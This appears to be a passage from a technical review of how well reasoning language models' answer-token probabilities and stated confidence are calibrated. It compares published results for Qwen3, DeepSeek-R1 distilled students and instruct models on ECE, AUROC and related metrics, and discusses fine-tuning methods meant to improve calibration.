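After the model finishes a reasoning trace r for input x, it gives the answer token a probability p(a | x, r). The overall probability of the answer, p(a | x), is the average of p(a | x, r) over all the traces the model might write, weighted by how likely each trace is.

Suppose a model must label a message as safe or unsafe. Half of its traces conclude that the message is safe and half that it is unsafe. After each trace, the model gives the label it has just reached a probability of 0.99. The averaged probability of "safe" is then

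$$0.5\times 0.99+0.5\times 0.01=0.50$$

The answer token's probability is 0.99 whichever label the model gives. If the model labels 100 messages like this one and gets half of them right, ECE is 0.49 using the answer-token probability and zero using the average.

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, shows where the missing doubt is. The total uncertainty about the answer splits into two parts:

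$$H(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_r\left[H(a\mid x,r)\right]+I(a;r\mid x)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after a trace is finished, and the second is the uncertainty about which trace the model will write. In the example, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Only 0.08 bits remain after the trace, so the answer token's probability does not reflect the other 92% of the uncertainty.

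The averaged probability can be overconfident too. If 90% of the traces reach the same wrong label, the average for that label is 0.89. A probability of 0.99 after a single trace can also be accurate, since on easy arithmetic the answers given that probability may well be right 99% of the time. It is too high when more than 1% of finished traces reach wrong conclusions, as happens on hard questions.

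### Answer tokens that copy the trace

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured answer-token probability in Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They call these models "base", but they used the released versions, which can already write reasoning traces, rather than the pretrained checkpoints. The two tasks were CommonsenseQA, the everyday-knowledge test that STaR also used, and content moderation, in which the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe".

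The models generated 64 outputs per question at a temperature of 1. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the final answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. The models' accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test questions was far lower than these probabilities, between 67% and 81%.

Yaldiz and colleagues propose that the answer token copies the answer already reached in the trace. If so, the token's probability measures how clearly the trace points to an answer and depends very little on whether that answer is correct. To test this, they took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced each trace with one that had led to a different label on another question in the same dataset. They then had the model give its most probable answer.

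| Measurement | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: answer tokens above 0.99 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Moderation: answer tokens above 0.99 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| CommonsenseQA: answers that followed the substitute trace | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Moderation: answers that followed the substitute trace | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

When the reasoning trace was replaced with one about another question, the answer switched to the substitute's label in at least 92% of cases, and the new answer token again had a probability close to 1. The substitute gave the model no good reason to change its answer. If the token's probability reflected the model's own assessment of the question, the conflict with the substitute should have lowered it.

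Both the original and the substitute traces in the swap experiment reached a definite conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a trace ends undecided. A copying mechanism could still produce a moderate probability after an undecided trace, because the trace would contain no single answer to copy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect. Its registered plan was to compute ECE from token probabilities and compare it with stated confidence. The plan conflicted with step-by-step reasoning, because a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C" in the trace heavily biases the probability of the final letter.

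*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which models reasoned and answered questions about images, then did so again with everything they had written so far still in view. The first answers had log-probabilities clearly below zero. After one round, the log-probabilities rose almost to zero, which means probabilities of almost 1, although accuracy did not improve. The paper argues that a single trace has a weaker version of this effect whenever its reasoning converges on a conclusion, even if it never states the answer. On one set of questions, traces that mentioned the chosen answer more often tended to give it a higher probability, including when it was wrong.

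Probabilities clustered near 1 can still carry some information. On the moderation questions, the untuned Qwen3 models had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.72, so right answers tended to have slightly higher probabilities than wrong ones. But a user who set a threshold at 0.9 or 0.95 would accept nearly every answer.

### Training on labels and training on traces

Yaldiz and colleagues then fine-tuned each model in two ways, using 500 training examples per task. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the correct label alone, preceded by an empty reasoning block for the commonsense questions. The second was reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model wrote a trace of up to 256 tokens and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table gives accuracy and ECE (in percentage points) on CommonsenseQA.

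| Model | Untuned: accuracy, ECE | Labels only: accuracy, ECE | Reinforcement learning: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.5%, 29.9 | 68.6%, 7.4 | 73.7%, 24.4 |
| 4B | 77.0%, 21.0 | 79.1%, 8.8 | 81.8%, 17.0 |
| 8B | 80.5%, 16.8 | 81.3%, 6.0 | 83.8%, 14.8 |

If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. This sum is 97.4% for the untuned 1.7B model and 98.1% after reinforcement learning, so confidence rose slightly and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more. Fine-tuning on labels lowered the sum to 75.9% with almost no change in accuracy.

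Training on labels also improved calibration on other questions. On OpenBookQA, a science test that none of the models had trained on, the 1.7B model's ECE was 19.0 points before tuning, 4.6 after training on labels and 11.5 after reinforcement learning.

For both methods, Yaldiz and colleagues chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, which makes the results look better than they would on fresh data. On the commonsense questions, the two fine-tuned versions differ both in how they were trained and in whether they write a trace before answering. They also don't specify which prompt produced the untuned figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from training on labels and how much from leaving out the trace.

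It would be easy to conclude from these figures that supervised fine-tuning calibrates a model and reinforcement learning doesn't. For fine-tuning on reasoning traces, that conclusion would be wrong. With labels alone, the loss on an example is −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label, so the model must predict the label from the question. With traces, the loss has two terms:

$$-\log p(r,a\mid x)=-\log p(r\mid x)-\log p(a\mid x,r)$$

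The answer appears only in the second term, after the trace has already determined it. Take the earlier example of 1,000 questions that a model can't tell apart, 70% of which have the answer A. Training on labels teaches the model to give A a probability of 0.7. Training on traces that end in those same labels teaches it to write traces that end in A 70% of the time. After each trace, the model gives that trace's answer a probability of nearly 1, so the 0.7 appears only in how often its traces end in A.

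In that example, keeping only correct traces raised the share ending in A from 70% to 84%. A student trained on the filtered traces would conclude A more often than one trained on all of them, but both would give their answer token a probability close to 1 after every trace. Researchers therefore can't detect this distortion from the answer-token probability after a trace, but they can detect it from the averaged probability, which they usually estimate by agreement between samples.

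Despite its name, the reinforcement learning in this experiment is the method more similar to RFT, because both raise the probability of the model's own traces and answers when the answer is correct. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that even if an answer token's probability started out calibrated at 0.7, each rewarded trace would push it higher. The argument is stronger for RFT, which discards the wrong attempts that could push the probability back down. Yaldiz and colleagues haven't tested the argument on a model that started out well calibrated.

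Their remedy depends on those wrong attempts. It keeps the reinforcement-learning objective for the trace and adds a separate cross-entropy loss on the answer token. The target is a probability of 1 for the answer when it is right and an equal probability for every option when it is wrong, so five options would get 0.2 each. This lowered the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 24.4 to 16.0 points at the same accuracy. Giving the new loss five times the weight lowered it to 4.3, but ECE on OpenBookQA then rose from 5.3 to 9.6. A developer who has kept only correct traces could not apply this loss as designed, since every target would be 1.

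Isotonic regression rescales the probabilities after training by fitting a rising curve from confidence to accuracy on held-out questions. It reduced the reinforcement-learned 1.7B model's ECE on moderation from 12.2 to 4.8 points. But the model's AUROC there was only 0.57, so the rescaled probabilities matched its average accuracy without doing much to identify its mistakes.

### Factual questions

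Open factual questions are a harder test of the answer token's probability than multiple-choice questions, where a model can score fairly well by elimination or luck. A model that doesn't know a name or date will usually get an open question wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of open factual questions. It compared the mean probability of the tokens in each answer with the confidence the model stated for that answer. The table gives results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the average over three harder sets: EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

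| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-14B, three harder sets | 25.8% | 0.695 | 0.542 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4% | 0.302 | 0.247 |
| Ministral-3-8B, three harder sets | 21.3% | 0.753 | 0.634 |

Answer-token probability was a worse signal than stated confidence in every row. Adding accuracy to ECE again gives a rough average confidence, which for Qwen3-14B was about 0.98 on TriviaQA and 0.95 on the harder sets. Confidence therefore fell by only about 3 points while accuracy fell by 47. Answer-token probability was also poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On the harder sets, its AUROC was 0.59 for Qwen3-14B and 0.52 for Ministral-3-8B, almost no better than guessing, compared with 0.72 and 0.64 for stated confidence.

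Some of this overconfidence may come from Xi and colleagues' use of the mean token probability. If a name's three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99, because the first token makes the others predictable, the mean is 0.79. The actual probability of the whole name after that trace is the product, 0.39, so the mean obscures the uncertainty about the first token. Yaldiz and colleagues restricted answers to one token and still found values near 1, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

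The model's internal state at that point contains much more information about whether the answer is correct than the token probability does. Xi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the internal activations just before the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE was 0.015 on TriviaQA and no higher than 0.078 on any of the harder sets, although it was trained only on TriviaQA questions. The copying explanation therefore applies to the model's output, but the activations can still contain signs that the answer may be wrong even when the trace determines the answer token.

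*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, 2025) made a broader comparison, evaluating 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The results also favoured confidence expressed in words, which was better calibrated than token probabilities and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models included both reasoning and non-reasoning ones, so this ranking is not specific to models trained on traces.

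### DeepSeek students and their base checkpoints

None of the measurements above compares a model trained on filtered traces with the checkpoint it started from. The nearest published comparison, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more favourable conclusion. It measured the probability of the answer letter in base, instruct and reasoning models from several developers. The four multiple-choice test sets ranged from MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, to GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. For reasoning models, the probability was measured at the final letter, after the model had written a trace.

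Instruct models in most families put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, and so did two families of reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral. Müller and colleagues call this polarization. They distinguish it from overconfidence because users can't tell from nearly constant probabilities which answers to check. In Qwen3 and the models they label DeepSeek-R1, they found that probability remained spread over several letters and that calibration was largely preserved, or even better than in base models.

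The "DeepSeek-R1" models in this benchmark are two of the distilled students, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The finding is therefore direct evidence about training on filtered traces, and it goes against the expectation that such training makes the answer token's probability unreliable. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that these models weigh several options in their traces and so put less probability on a single final letter, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral commit to one option early. They didn't vary the training to test this.

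This result is hard to reconcile with that of Yaldiz and colleagues, who found near-certainty in other Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 reasoning model in Müller's benchmark is larger, with 30 billion parameters, and comes from a later release. GPQA is also much harder than CommonsenseQA, so traces may end less decisively. If the answer token copies the trace, a trace that leaves two options open should produce a spread of probability, so both results could be correct. Checking this would require sorting traces by how firmly they conclude and comparing the answer-token probabilities.

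The comparison with base models is also inexact. The benchmark includes no Qwen2.5 checkpoint to compare with the Qwen student. It does include Llama-3.1-70B, a pretrained model related to the Llama student, but DeepSeek trained that student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The base models also answered immediately, so their probability for a letter depends only on the question, while the students' probability also depends on the particular trace they generated first. The same mismatch affects any comparison with older work such as that of Kadavath and colleagues, who found in 2022 that base checkpoints were well calibrated on multiple choice when they answered directly.

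Three further studies include token-based confidence for a DeepSeek student or a model derived from one, but each lacks the right baseline. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the 8-billion-parameter Llama student on MMLU and found a much higher ECE than for Llama-2-7b-chat. Llama-2-7b-chat is an instruct model from an older generation, so the difference could have many causes other than the traces. The errors are also suspiciously large. Huang and colleagues report that the older model's highest ECE is no more than 0.7 and that the student's is higher than the older model's. An overconfident model can reach an ECE of 0.7 only if its accuracy is 30% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Problems with answer formats or with traces cut off at 128 or 512 tokens may have inflated these figures.

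In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) further trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with several kinds of reinforcement learning. They computed confidence from token probabilities for one of these methods, C²GSPG, which adds a confidence term to the training objective.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 0.087 |
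| AIME 2024 | 46.6% | 0.334 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.9% | 0.427 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.6% | 0.471 |

Wang, Zuo and colleagues also report how much of each ECE comes from overconfidence, so the model's average confidence can be calculated. It is between 0.79 and 0.82 on all four tests, although accuracy varies by 57 points. Because its confidence barely changes with difficulty, the model is somewhat underconfident on MATH-500 and badly overconfident on the other three. Its average confidence is well below the 0.99 seen elsewhere, which suggests that the score covers more of the output than the answer token. The researchers used only a probe to measure the student's confidence before this extra training, so the effect of the original traces remains unknown.

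*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives token-based results for a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-7B, presumably the same Qwen student, on tasks such as labelling hate speech. With confidence measured as the geometric mean of token probabilities, the model's ECE ranged from 0.030 on statements about US monetary policy to 0.369 on hate speech. The low ECE doesn't show that the confidence was useful, because the Brier score on the monetary-policy set was 0.247, and a model that was right half the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

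There appears to be no published measurement of answer-token calibration for an RFT model against its base checkpoint, or for a DeepSeek student that must answer without a trace. Such an experiment would take little compute. A researcher could give Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its DeepSeek student the same multiple-choice questions, once with the answer forced immediately and once after a trace. Comparing the two models' immediate answers would show whether training on traces had changed the model's initial confidence, and comparing their answers after a trace would show whether the student's traces produce more confidence than their accuracy warrants. The immediate answers would need careful interpretation, since the student was trained to write a trace first and the format is unfamiliar to it.

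Jiang and colleagues did half of this experiment in their medical audit. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on filtered traces lowered the probability it gave its eventual answer before any reasoning. But they did not compare these early probabilities with accuracy, so the drop could mean either better calibration or greater dependence on the trace.

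## Stated confidence on hard reasoning problems

On hard mathematics and science questions, the DeepSeek students' stated confidence has a much lower ECE than that of instruct models of the same size. On competition mathematics, nearly all of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because the students state about as much confidence as the instruct models but get far more answers right. On some other tests, the students also state less confidence, though whether they do depends on how the researchers ask for it.

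A stated percentage can vary more than an answer token's probability, because a finished trace may almost completely determine the answer without determining the confidence the model states with it.

### Instruct models, students and DeepSeek-R1

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared eight models that differ mainly in their later training. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, they tested a Qwen2.5 instruct model, the DeepSeek student of the same size, and a version of that student that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning (DeepCoder-14B on coding problems, Skywork-32B on mathematics). The other two models were DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model, and DeepSeek-R1 itself.

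The AIME test combined the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, and each model attempted every problem five times. The science questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 1,500 from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test that covers 285 graduate disciplines. In the main prompt, Zeng and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step and then give its best guess with a confidence from 0% to 100%. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, allowed up to 32,000 tokens and computed ECE with ten bins. A variant of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin gave almost the same values.

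Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 11.3%, 0.760, 0.670 | 35.8%, 0.469, 0.637 | 29.3%, 0.514, 0.597 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.7%, 0.342, 0.847 | 54.0%, 0.244, 0.737 | 40.7%, 0.386, 0.633 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 57.7%, 0.222, 0.873 | 56.1%, 0.225, 0.779 | 41.4%, 0.378, 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7%, 0.752, 0.695 | 39.4%, 0.411, 0.603 | 31.2%, 0.446, 0.644 |
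| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7%, 0.240, 0.813 | 62.6%, 0.217, 0.798 | 48.1%, 0.352, 0.659 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3%, 0.183, 0.928 | 63.6%, 0.174, 0.790 | 50.4%, 0.298, 0.665 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0%, 0.570, 0.798 | 48.5%, 0.354, 0.719 | 39.3%, 0.427, 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0%, 0.136, 0.942 | 68.7%, 0.082, 0.793 | 60.3%, 0.160, 0.657 |

Both students have a lower ECE than their instruct counterparts on all three tests. But Zeng and colleagues did not test the Qwen2.5 base checkpoints that the students started from, so the students may be no better calibrated than those checkpoints.

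### Higher accuracy or better confidence

A lower ECE can come from higher accuracy or from lower confidence, and the published figures allow a rough split between the two. Accuracy plus ECE, the earlier estimate of average confidence, is strictly an upper limit on it, because ECE adds up the absolute gaps in the bins:

$$\overline{\text{conf}}-\text{acc}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)\le \text{ECE}$$

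The limit is exact when no bin is underconfident. The table gives each model's accuracy plus ECE, in percent, and adds LiveBench-Reasoning, a set of 150 logic puzzles that Zeng and colleagues also ran five times.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 87.3 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 92.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 80.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 84.9 |
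| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.9 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 89.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.7 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| Skywork-32B | 69.6 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 |

On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student was 56 points more accurate than the instruct model, and its average confidence was about 5 points higher. The gain in accuracy therefore accounts for the whole fall in ECE, from 0.752 to 0.240, and the rise in confidence made that fall slightly smaller. If the student's average confidence had been 85%, the same as the instruct model's, its ECE could have been as low as 0.19.

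The 14-billion-parameter student did become less confident. On AIME, its accuracy was 35 points higher than the instruct model's and its average confidence was 6 points lower, so lower confidence accounted for about 15% of the fall in ECE. The two sizes differ in the same way on the other tests. The student's sum is lower than the instruct model's on all four at 14 billion parameters, but higher on three at 32 billion. Because the sums are upper limits, gaps of a few points could partly reflect underconfident bins.

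The instruct models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct stated about 85% confidence on AIME, where it solved one in ten problems, and about 76% on SuperGPQA, where it answered nearly a third correctly. The student's sums stayed between 83% and 90% while its accuracy ranged from 48% to 73%.

DeepSeek-R1 and the larger student were nearly equally accurate on AIME, solving 68.0% and 65.7% of the problems, but R1 had a lower ECE (0.136 against 0.240) and a higher AUROC (0.942 against 0.813). On GPQA Diamond, R1 was 6 points more accurate than the student, yet its stated confidence was about 7 points lower. The student had therefore acquired most of R1's accuracy on these two tests but not its calibration. R1 also differs from the student in size and later training, so distillation alone may not explain the gap.

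### Separating right answers from wrong ones

On GPQA Diamond, AUROC rose from 0.603 for the 32-billion-parameter instruct model to 0.798 for the student. With 198 questions, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy catching up with average confidence can't by itself raise AUROC. The student's stated confidence was less inflated relative to accuracy, and it also better separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

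The AIME gains are similar in size but less certain. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave only 29 correct answers in 300 attempts, and many of these were presumably repeated successes on the same few problems. A change in its confidence on two or three problems could therefore change its AUROC considerably.

AUROC improved little on SuperGPQA, the largest of the tests. It was 0.644 for the 32-billion-parameter instruct model, 0.659 for the student and 0.657 for DeepSeek-R1. R1's confidence was no better than the student's at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE was less than half as large because R1 was more accurate and stated less confidence overall.

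Zeng and colleagues also report AUPRC-N, a measure on which the students often did worse. Suppose a user checks answers in order, starting with the least confident. At each point, precision is the share of checked answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the user has found. AUPRC-N is the area under the curve of precision against recall. On AIME it fell from 0.959 for the larger instruct model to 0.753 for the student. Zeng and colleagues take such falls to mean that the student's errors had become harder to identify from its confidence.

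The fall in score doesn't support that reading, because ranking answers at random gives a score roughly equal to the share of answers that are wrong. The instruct model was wrong 90% of the time on AIME, so random confidence values would have given it about 0.90. The last two columns below show where each model's score lies between the chance level and a perfect score of 1.

| Test | Instruct 32B: AUPRC-N, chance | Student 32B: AUPRC-N, chance | Instruct: share of possible gain | Student: share of possible gain |
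|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.959, 0.903 | 0.753, 0.343 | 58% | 62% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.668, 0.606 | 0.630, 0.374 | 16% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 0.776, 0.688 | 0.642, 0.519 | 28% | 26% |

Relative to chance, the student did about as well as the instruct model on AIME and SuperGPQA and clearly better on GPQA Diamond. A user who rechecks the student's least confident answers will find fewer mistakes than one who rechecks the instruct model's, mostly because the student makes fewer mistakes overall.

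### Asking in a second turn

The size of the students' advantage depends heavily on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues also tried a two-turn prompt, which they call self-reflection. They have the model answer without giving a confidence, then show it the problem and its solution and ask how confident it is in that solution. The table compares ECE under this prompt and the main one.

| Model | AIME: one turn | AIME: two turns | SuperGPQA: one turn | SuperGPQA: two turns |
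|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.760 | 0.422 | 0.514 | 0.474 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.342 | 0.223 | 0.386 | 0.420 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.752 | 0.289 | 0.446 | 0.382 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.352 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.265 |

At 32 billion parameters, the gap between the instruct model and the student on AIME shrank from 0.51 to 0.10. If the instruct model still solved about 10% of the problems, its average confidence must have dropped from about 85% to at most 39%. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives an upper limit of 78%, so the model did not simply lower its confidence on everything. Its stated confidence could reflect the poor quality of its AIME solutions, but it didn't do so with the one-turn prompt.

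On SuperGPQA, the second turn nearly erased the larger student's advantage, even though that student was 17 points more accurate in the main run. Changing only the scale, from percentages to probabilities between 0 and 1, made much less difference on AIME. Every prompt includes a sample output with 80% confidence, which may have pulled the models towards that value.

### Multiple-choice reasoning with named levels of confidence

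Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruct or non-reasoning counterparts from the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, OR1-Preview (Skywork's further-trained version of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), QwQ, GLM-Z1, EXAONE-Deep and Qwen3 in thinking mode. The comparison used six datasets. Two test factual knowledge, and the other four each contain 1,000 questions, either mathematical or non-mathematical, from SuperGPQA or MMLU-Pro.

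Yoon and colleagues prompted models to reason about the question, then reason about how confident to be, and then choose one of ten named confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely reasoned about their confidence, so the researchers added a sentence to the end of these models' traces that began an assessment of confidence, and had them continue from there. The results for the student therefore reflect its behavior when prompted to reconsider, not its default behavior.

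The table gives the results for the student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The "constant" column shows the Brier score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. This column helps separate out the effect of accuracy, since an accurate model can get a low Brier score even if its confidence is uninformative.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier, constant | AUROC |
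|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | Instruct | 48.5% | 0.230 | 0.295 | 0.250 | 0.621 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | Student | 59.2% | 0.115 | 0.218 | 0.242 | 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other | Instruct | 33.3% | 0.431 | 0.416 | 0.222 | 0.522 |
| SuperGPQA, other | Student | 40.1% | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.240 | 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Instruct | 66.9% | 0.094 | 0.170 | 0.221 | 0.806 |
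| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Student | 78.5% | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.169 | 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | Instruct | 56.0% | 0.230 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.636 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | Student | 64.6% | 0.039 | 0.213 | 0.229 | 0.654 |

The student's confidence beat the constant on three of the four sets, while the instruct model's did so on only one. This is better evidence of improved confidence than a lower ECE alone. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, both models did worse than the constant and their AUROC was close to 0.5, so neither model's confidence was very useful there.

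On non-mathematical questions, lower confidence reduced ECE more than higher accuracy did. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, accuracy plus ECE fell from 76% for the instruct model to 65% for the student, so lower confidence contributed about 12 of the 19 points by which ECE fell, and higher accuracy contributed 7. On the non-mathematical MMLU-Pro questions, lower confidence contributed a little over half of the reduction. On mathematical SuperGPQA questions, higher accuracy accounted for almost all of the reduction, as it had on AIME.

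In Zeng and colleagues' study, the same student's stated confidence on SuperGPQA was about 83%, higher than the instruct model's. In Yoon and colleagues' study, it was at most 71% on the mathematical questions and 65% on the rest. The two studies used different samples of questions, but the forced assessment and the named confidence levels probably explain more of the difference. Yoon and colleagues found that asking for a bare number worsened the student's calibration on factual questions. Determining whether distillation lowers stated confidence at this model size would require holding the prompt fixed.

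### Where AUROC did not improve

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the other three, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on the mathematical questions in SuperGPQA (0.681 against 0.633) and MMLU-Pro (0.794 against 0.783), and EXAONE-3.5 beat EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical questions in SuperGPQA (0.567 against 0.542).

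Yoon and colleagues trace the exceptions to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When it was not, the model picked the closest option and stated 85%. A missing answer usually means the working was wrong, so the two confidence levels partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned. It is real on a multiple-choice test but would disappear on open questions, where the model has no options to check its answer against. The reasoning models still had better Brier scores in all three cases, because 85% was far too high for answers that were mostly guesses.

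The count of 33 needs two corrections. First, the DeepSeek student's ECE on mathematical MMLU-Pro questions was slightly worse than the instruct model's (0.105 against 0.094), which adds a fourth exception if ECE counts, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Second, the published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimals on all six datasets. Two separately trained models would almost never produce such a match, so one set is probably a copy of the other, and the comparisons may cover five distinct models rather than six. Neither correction changes the overall direction of the results.

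### Further reinforcement learning

DeepCoder and Skywork are DeepSeek students trained further with reinforcement learning. Both have a lower ECE than the student they started from on all three tests in Zeng and colleagues' main comparison. DeepCoder's ECE improved on AIME because its accuracy rose by 11 points, while its average confidence fell by about one point. Its ECE on the science questions barely changed. Skywork's accuracy on those questions was only 1 to 2 points above the student's, but its stated confidence was about 3 points lower, so part of its improvement there came from the drop in confidence.

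Skywork solved 51.3% of the AIME problems, while the student it was trained from solved 65.7%. Single runs on AIME vary a lot. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of one model that scored from 43.3% to 70.0% on the 2025 problems. Averaging five runs over two years' exams removes most of that variation, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 14 points. Zeng and colleagues offer no specific explanation. Skywork's ECE of 0.183 on AIME reflects a large drop in confidence, to an average of 70% at most. The causes of the drops in accuracy and confidence are both unclear.

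In Yoon and colleagues' results, the same Skywork model has a lower ECE than the student on all four reasoning sets. Its AUROC is higher than the student's on the non-mathematical questions but lower on the mathematical ones, the kind it was trained on with reinforcement learning.

The confidence-margin study by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, which supplied the token-based figures for C²GSPG, found less favourable results for reinforcement learning. They ran GRPO on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rewarding only correct answers, and measured confidence with a probe of the model's internal activations. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 29.3% to 37.3%, and ECE rose from 0.155 to 0.195. Averaged over five mathematics tests, ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130, but it fell on code, logic and science questions. These figures don't directly contradict the Skywork and DeepCoder results, because confidence measured by a probe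 and confidence stated as a percentage can move in different directions.

Their own method, RLCM, rewards the model when the probe's confidence is higher at promising points in a trace than at unpromising ones. They cut each trace at several points b and force an answer four times at each. If at least half of the forced answers are right, the point belongs to the set B⁺, and otherwise to B⁻. The added reward is the difference in average probe confidence C between the two sets:

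$$R_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+}C_b-\frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-}C_b$$

With this term weighted at 0.1, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 36.0% and ECE was 0.123. The comparison with GRPO is somewhat uneven because RLCM's probe was trained alongside the model, while the GRPO model's probe was trained afterwards on traces from 80 problems. GRPO sharply reduced the frequency of self-correcting phrases in AIME traces, while RLCM kept it close to the student's level.

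Only one method in this study, RLCR, used stated confidence. RLCR, which other researchers had introduced, gives a reward of z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. After this training, the model had an ECE of 0.065 on MATH-500, 0.321 on AIME 2025 and 0.562 on GPQA Diamond. All of the error was overconfidence, so its average confidence was about 95%, 68% and 94%. The model was trained on mathematics, and its confidence was lower on the harder mathematics test. Its confidence stayed high on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, although it answered only 38% of them correctly. An appendix gives an average stated confidence of only 0.23 for RLCR on an unnamed test, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

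Wang, Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for why a reward for calibration may not be enough. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model actually states. Let π_i be the probability that the model states the value c_i, u_i the expected reward for doing so, and J the average reward over all the values. The gradient for the logit η_i, the raw score from which the model computes π_i, is

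$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

If a model states 30% in one sample out of 1,000, the average update towards 30% is a thousandth of the difference in reward, even when 30% would be the best value. A model that almost always states one of a few high values when reinforcement learning begins will therefore move away from them slowly.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but did not raise its AUROC, and the model still stated few distinct confidence values per question. From MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

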